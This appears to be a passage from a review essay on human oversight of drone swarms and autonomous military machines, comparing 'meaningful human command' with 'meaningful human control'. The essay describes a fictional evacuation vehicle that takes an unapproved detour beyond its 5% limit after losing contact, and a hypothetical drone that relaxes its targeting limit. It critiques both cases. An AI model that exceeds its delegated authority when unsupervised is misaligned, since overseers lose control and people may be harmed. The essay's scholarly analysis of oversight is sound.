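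In a larger study of predictability, *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues recruited 180 people to run simulated parcel deliveries by drone. Adding drones sped up delivery but cost more, so the operator had to find the smallest number that would finish on time. A formal model of the mission estimated the completion time with the current number of drones. Showing operators this estimate improved the team's performance without significantly increasing the operators' workload. This is good evidence that a single well-chosen prediction can help people plan. It has less to do with oversight, because a person can use an accurate forecast without having to question it.

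Reliable automation can also leave an operator with too little to do. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022), a review that Hussein and Abbass co-wrote, notes that both too much and too little work can reduce situation awareness and performance. To address this, it proposes adaptive autonomy, in which a software agent shifts tasks between the operator and the swarm during the mission. Sensors on the operator's body would help the agent estimate workload, fatigue and attention. If the operator's attention lapsed, the agent could reduce the swarm's autonomy to re-engage them.

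### Explanations that nobody can contest

Anthony Longo, a researcher at Tilburg University, sees a new problem in this remedy. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a November report for a Dutch project on drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services, Longo (2026) calls it "asymmetric transparency". The system measures the operator ever more closely, but the operator may not know why the swarm's autonomy has changed or which bodily signal triggered it. Longo also warns that employers could reuse data collected to detect fatigue to decide on promotions or discipline.

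Longo's broader objection applies to every tool the group has proposed. Drawing on earlier work by Edwards and Veale and by Henin and Le Métayer, he warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which a system provides explanations but nobody can review them or correct mistakes. A dashboard might show that a site has priority because of an 85% thermal match and unusual movement. That may satisfy a formal requirement for explanation, but it is little use to an operator who can't look at the thermal image, challenge the classification or correct it. The person nearest the system may then routinely approve its output and take the blame when it fails.

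This objection is consistent with the trust experiments. Participants could reject any recommendation, which is the remedy Longo asks for, and trust based on transparency was associated with better use of that remedy. The experiment with the 75% reliable recommender gives him some support, since confidence scores did not help and are among the features he expects on a hollow dashboard.

JSwarm is more vulnerable to the objection because it assumes, for simplicity, that the sheepdog has complete and accurate information. With real sensors, an explanation can accurately report what the software computed and still be wrong about the world. If the sheepdog leaves the flock and reports that robot 12 has strayed, the operator needs another way to check robot 12's position, such as a camera or the robot's own signal, and enough time and authority to call the sheepdog back. Longo would also keep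 tamper-proof records so that investigators could later determine whether the fault was in the software or in the procedure the operator had to follow.

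## Human command in place of continuous control

An operator can call a sheepdog back only while the radio link works, and in war the enemy will try to disrupt the link. In *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026), Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad, Austin Wyatt and Abbass argue that military commanders should tell a robot what the mission is for and how much risk is acceptable, then leave it to work out the details, rather than rely on continuous supervision.

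They offer this as a replacement for "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Many governments and campaigners agree that people must keep such control but have never settled what it requires.

### Command, control and intent

The paper takes its definitions of command and control from Australian military doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and the job is to make decisions and lead. Control is a narrower authority over part of what a subordinate unit does, and it concerns how orders are carried out.

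Mission command leaves most of the execution to subordinates. The commander sets limits on risk and gives an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Subordinates then show "disciplined initiative", solving problems without waiting for new orders, as long as they serve the intent and respect the limits. The approach goes back to the Prussian army. NATO has adopted it, although Western armies practise it in quite different ways.

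Under meaningful human command, the subordinate can be a machine. That machine may divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines, so a swarm could be commanded this way.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt introduced the term in a 2023 chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, for a different scheme. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Before a mission, a commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts on an "advance control directive" that sets out what the machine may do in many possible situations. They would rehearse a fast cyber defence in slow motion and a slow undersea patrol at high speed, so people could think through each decision at their own pace. Devitt expects these orders to be more detailed than orders to people,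 whereas Hepworth and his co-authors want machines to work from the kind of brief order that officers already give each other.

### The case for delegating

The 2026 paper's first reason for favoring command over continuous control is that continuous supervision needs a steady radio link, often with high bandwidth, and an enemy can jam it. A machine with delegated authority can carry on without the link.

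The second reason is speed. Armies want autonomous machines partly because they sense and react faster than people, and requiring an operator to approve each action loses that advantage. Devitt adds that training can speed up rule-of-thumb decisions but not careful deliberation. There is also some evidence that people make poor low-level controllers. In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein and Abbass (2018) cite simulated foraging missions in which even simple autonomous swarms outperformed swarms under a person's direct control, although people adapted better to unstructured environments. They also warn that greater autonomy can leave people less aware of what is happening.

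Army officers are already accountable for their subordinates without watching each of them. Hepworth and his co-authors therefore reject the idea that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap", because a chain of people always decides to build, approve and deploy them. They conclude that a commander can delegate authority within tested and certified bounds and remain accountable for the result.

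The first two reasons show that continuous control can be impossible or have serious drawbacks, but not that delegation is acceptable in those cases, since an army could also keep the machine at home or have it stop when the link fails. The argument therefore rests mainly on the comparison with human subordinates, which is imperfect. A sergeant can refuse an unlawful order and can face a court martial for exceeding a lawful one. A machine can't share the blame in this way, so all of it falls on people, who may have been unable to foresee what the machine would do. The paper accepts that designers cannot always predict a machine's actions, and proposes shaping those actions through constraints and preferences that reflect the commander's legal and ethical duties.

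### An evacuation with a broken link

The paper illustrates its proposal with a fictional story. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack and needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air, so the commander turns to an autonomous ground vehicle certified for such missions.

The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly hidden track that debris may block, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander chooses the track, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and adds two conditions. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

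On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, which is within its authority, so it only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and going round it adds 7%. The vehicle tries to send a message but fails because it is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. When it is partway round, the commander receives the notification and approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the field hospital.

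Whether the vehicle exceeded its orders depends on what the 5% meant. The commander had asked the vehicle to notify and recommend, not to request permission. On that reading, the vehicle did what it could and needed no approval. But the paper treats the 5% as a limit on the vehicle's authority, calls the detour "originally unapproved" and has the commander note that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 7% includes the earlier slowdown. If it doesn't, the total delay is closer to 10%, or twice the limit.

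If the 5% was a limit, the commander's approval partly ordered the detour and partly accepted what the vehicle had already done. The commander could presumably still have ordered the vehicle back, so the approval did decide the rest of the detour.

Hepworth and his co-authors see the detour as mission command working as it should, and a good human driver with a dying passenger would probably have done the same. But the general rule is troubling, because the vehicle's own software gave it more freedom at the moment when nobody could reach it. Hussein and Abbass had identified this problem in 2018, writing that the main drawback of systems that adjust their own autonomy is that the automation, rather than the human, holds the authority to delegate.

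One more sentence in the order would have helped: "If you can't reach me, take any covered route that adds less than 10%." The commander would then have made the decision in advance. Devitt's scheme would require something like this, because a machine under an advance control directive cannot deviate from its authorised actions. Without such a clause, the machine might have had to wait at the tree. Devitt concedes that planning ahead is hard, and cites evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. A mission may also have gaps that a clause about lost contact doesn't cover.

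The story is also an easy case because the vehicle is trying to save a life. An armed drone with orders to attack only inside a certain area might lose contact just as a target appeared slightly outside it. The same reasoning, that the wider purpose justifies relaxing a limit, would let the drone fire, and later approval could not undo the attack. The paper lists the intent to harm first among the things that set military robots apart, but its example does not involve a machine deciding to use force.

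### From "yes and no" to "yes"

The 2026 paper uses the story to revise a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker, a security scholar who asked which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. According to the Association of the United States Army, Bunker held that mission command was designed solely for humans, and that machines do not understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. The paper agrees with him that machines can accept risk but cannot take part in mutual trust. It changes his answer on four other principles from "yes and no" to "yes".

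| Upgraded principle | The 2026 paper's reason |
|---|---|
| Shared understanding | A machine can build a working model of the mission and its limits, though not a human kind of understanding |
| Commander's intent | The intent supplies goals and limits that can steer the machine's choices |
| Mission orders | Such orders state the result and the constraints but leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | The vehicle in the story solved a problem that nobody had programmed it for, while guided by the intent |

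Hepworth and his co-authors also cite their literature review and recent advances in AI, but they draw much of the support for the upgrades from the story. A story can illustrate how a machine would behave if it followed a principle, but it can't show that a machine would follow it, because the writers decided that the vehicle would interpret its orders sensibly and that the soldier would live.

The upgrade for shared understanding is the hardest to accept. Later in the same paper, they write that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" in the research on people working with robots. Without a measure, a commander can't check before a mission whether the vehicle has understood its orders. In the story, the vehicle repeats them back as a soldier would, but a system can repeat an order accurately and still apply it badly when a tree blocks the road. An answer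 of "yes, for some tasks and after testing" would fit the evidence better, and it is close to Bunker's "yes and no".

The example also involves a single vehicle, with one route and one arrival time. A swarm can split or lose members, so a commander would have to specify which robots' delay counts towards the 5% and how many robots the swarm may leave behind.

### Does control require constant oversight?

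The paper defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in its actions. The operator does not have to steer the system but must have enough information and time to intervene. Control defined this way conflicts with autonomy.

The paper bases its definition on reviews which found that existing definitions commonly require a way to intervene. Devitt likewise reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation.

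A well-developed alternative does not require direct intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The paper's example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results on the test photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The second condition, "tracing", is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

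A person can meet these conditions from a distance and well before the machine acts, so the evacuation could count as under meaningful human control. The vehicle tracked the commander's reasons, since it kept trying to save the soldier and stay hidden as conditions changed. Tracing depends on whether the commander knew that the vehicle would relax its limits after losing contact, a detail the story omits.

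On this account, command is a way of achieving meaningful control and does not need to replace it. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on commanding partnerships of soldiers and machines, similarly concludes that standard army practices already give commanders an acceptable, though not absolute, level of meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have less confidence in existing practices. They argue that following NATO's procedures for choosing targets may not keep commanders in control of autonomous weapons. A commander would need to know how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and may be unable to judge all of this. In one case they describe, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders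 accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Someone in the chain of command could be blamed, but nobody in it would have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility needed to prevent the harm.

This is a serious objection to the claim that command already solves the problem of accountability. Hepworth and his co-authors partly answer it by calling for certification, realistic training with the machines, and close work between designers and military users. But then accountability depends on how well armies do these things, not just on having a commander at the top.

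The choice between "command" and "control" also matters in diplomacy. In the title of its November statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC still urges states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". United Nations talks that month produced only a watered-down agreement after opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. If "command" replaced "control" in such texts, a state could more easily claim to comply while fielding weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

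### What the sheepdog needs to know

Meaningful human command also differs from the 2021 model of Abbass and Hunjet. In that model, the farmer keeps the mission and gives the dog only concrete tasks, whereas in the 2026 paper the machine receives the purpose itself.

In the evacuation, a vehicle ordered only to follow the track, without knowing the commander's purpose, would have had no basis for choosing between waiting at the tree and going round it. But engineers must express that purpose in a form that software can use, and the paper suggests the group's own JSwarm and Onto4MAT as starting points. This approach may also reduce the secrecy that Abbass and Hunjet valued, because an enemy who captured a machine carrying the commander's intent might be able to read it.

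The two designs can work together. A commander could give the intent to an artificial sheepdog, which would guide a swarm of simple robots that know nothing about the intent. But the sheepdog would have to take over much of the farmer's planning. According to the 2026 paper, a robot with only a few actions in very constrained settings would be of little use to a commander. That description fits the mostly reactive sheepdogs in the group's herding simulations.

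### A joystick against four commands

The 2026 paper reports no experiment, but a study from outside Abbass's group tested part of the idea, namely whether people do better when they leave the details to the machine. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) asked 24 people to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen in virtual reality. The agents were boids that fled from a single helper. In one condition, participants steered the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", and the software worked out the path.

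For "drive", the software sent the helper to a point P behind the flock:

P = C − (R + d)·û

Here C is the centre of the flock's outline, R is the distance from C to the furthest point of the outline, d is a safety margin, and û is a vector of length one pointing from the flock towards the pen. If R were 5 m and d were 2 m, the helper would head for a point 7 m behind the centre. The software updated this point as the flock moved.

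Every participant used both interfaces, and the researchers varied the order. With each interface, participants had a 90-second practice round and then two 90-second scored rounds, one with a tightly knit flock and one with a looser flock.

| Measure | Joystick | High-level commands |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents in the pen, out of 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Average workload rating on a 21-point scale | 11.87 | 9.66 |
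| Participants who preferred it | 10 | 14 |

The differences in score and workload were statistically significant. Yadav and colleagues had expected the commands to help most with the looser flock, but the advantage did not differ significantly between the two flocks. These results therefore give little support to their suggestion that the commands make performance more robust.

Both conditions used a helper that the swarm fled from, so the study supports high-level commands over a joystick but doesn't test whether shepherding works better than leaders or broadcast orders. The buttons also had built-in rules for where a herding dog should stand, which joystick users had to discover in a minute and a half of practice. More practice might narrow the gap. No condition tested the helper alone, so the results don't show how much the person contributed. The setting was also easy, with flat ground,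 no obstacles, no communication delay and software that had access to every agent's position.

The commands resemble a farmer's "come-bye" to a sheepdog more than a commander's intent. Participants chose each manoeuvre, watched the result and could change the command at any time. The study is therefore better evidence for the 2021 division of labour, in which the person plans and the dog carries out concrete tasks, than for giving a machine the purpose of a mission and then losing contact with it.

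The ten people who preferred the joystick did so even though average scores with it were half as high. One of them liked having control over the helper at all times. When the researchers asked for an ideal design, 14 of the 24 participants suggested combining the commands with direct steering, so they could take over if, for example, the flock split. On a battlefield, direct steering would again depend on a working link.
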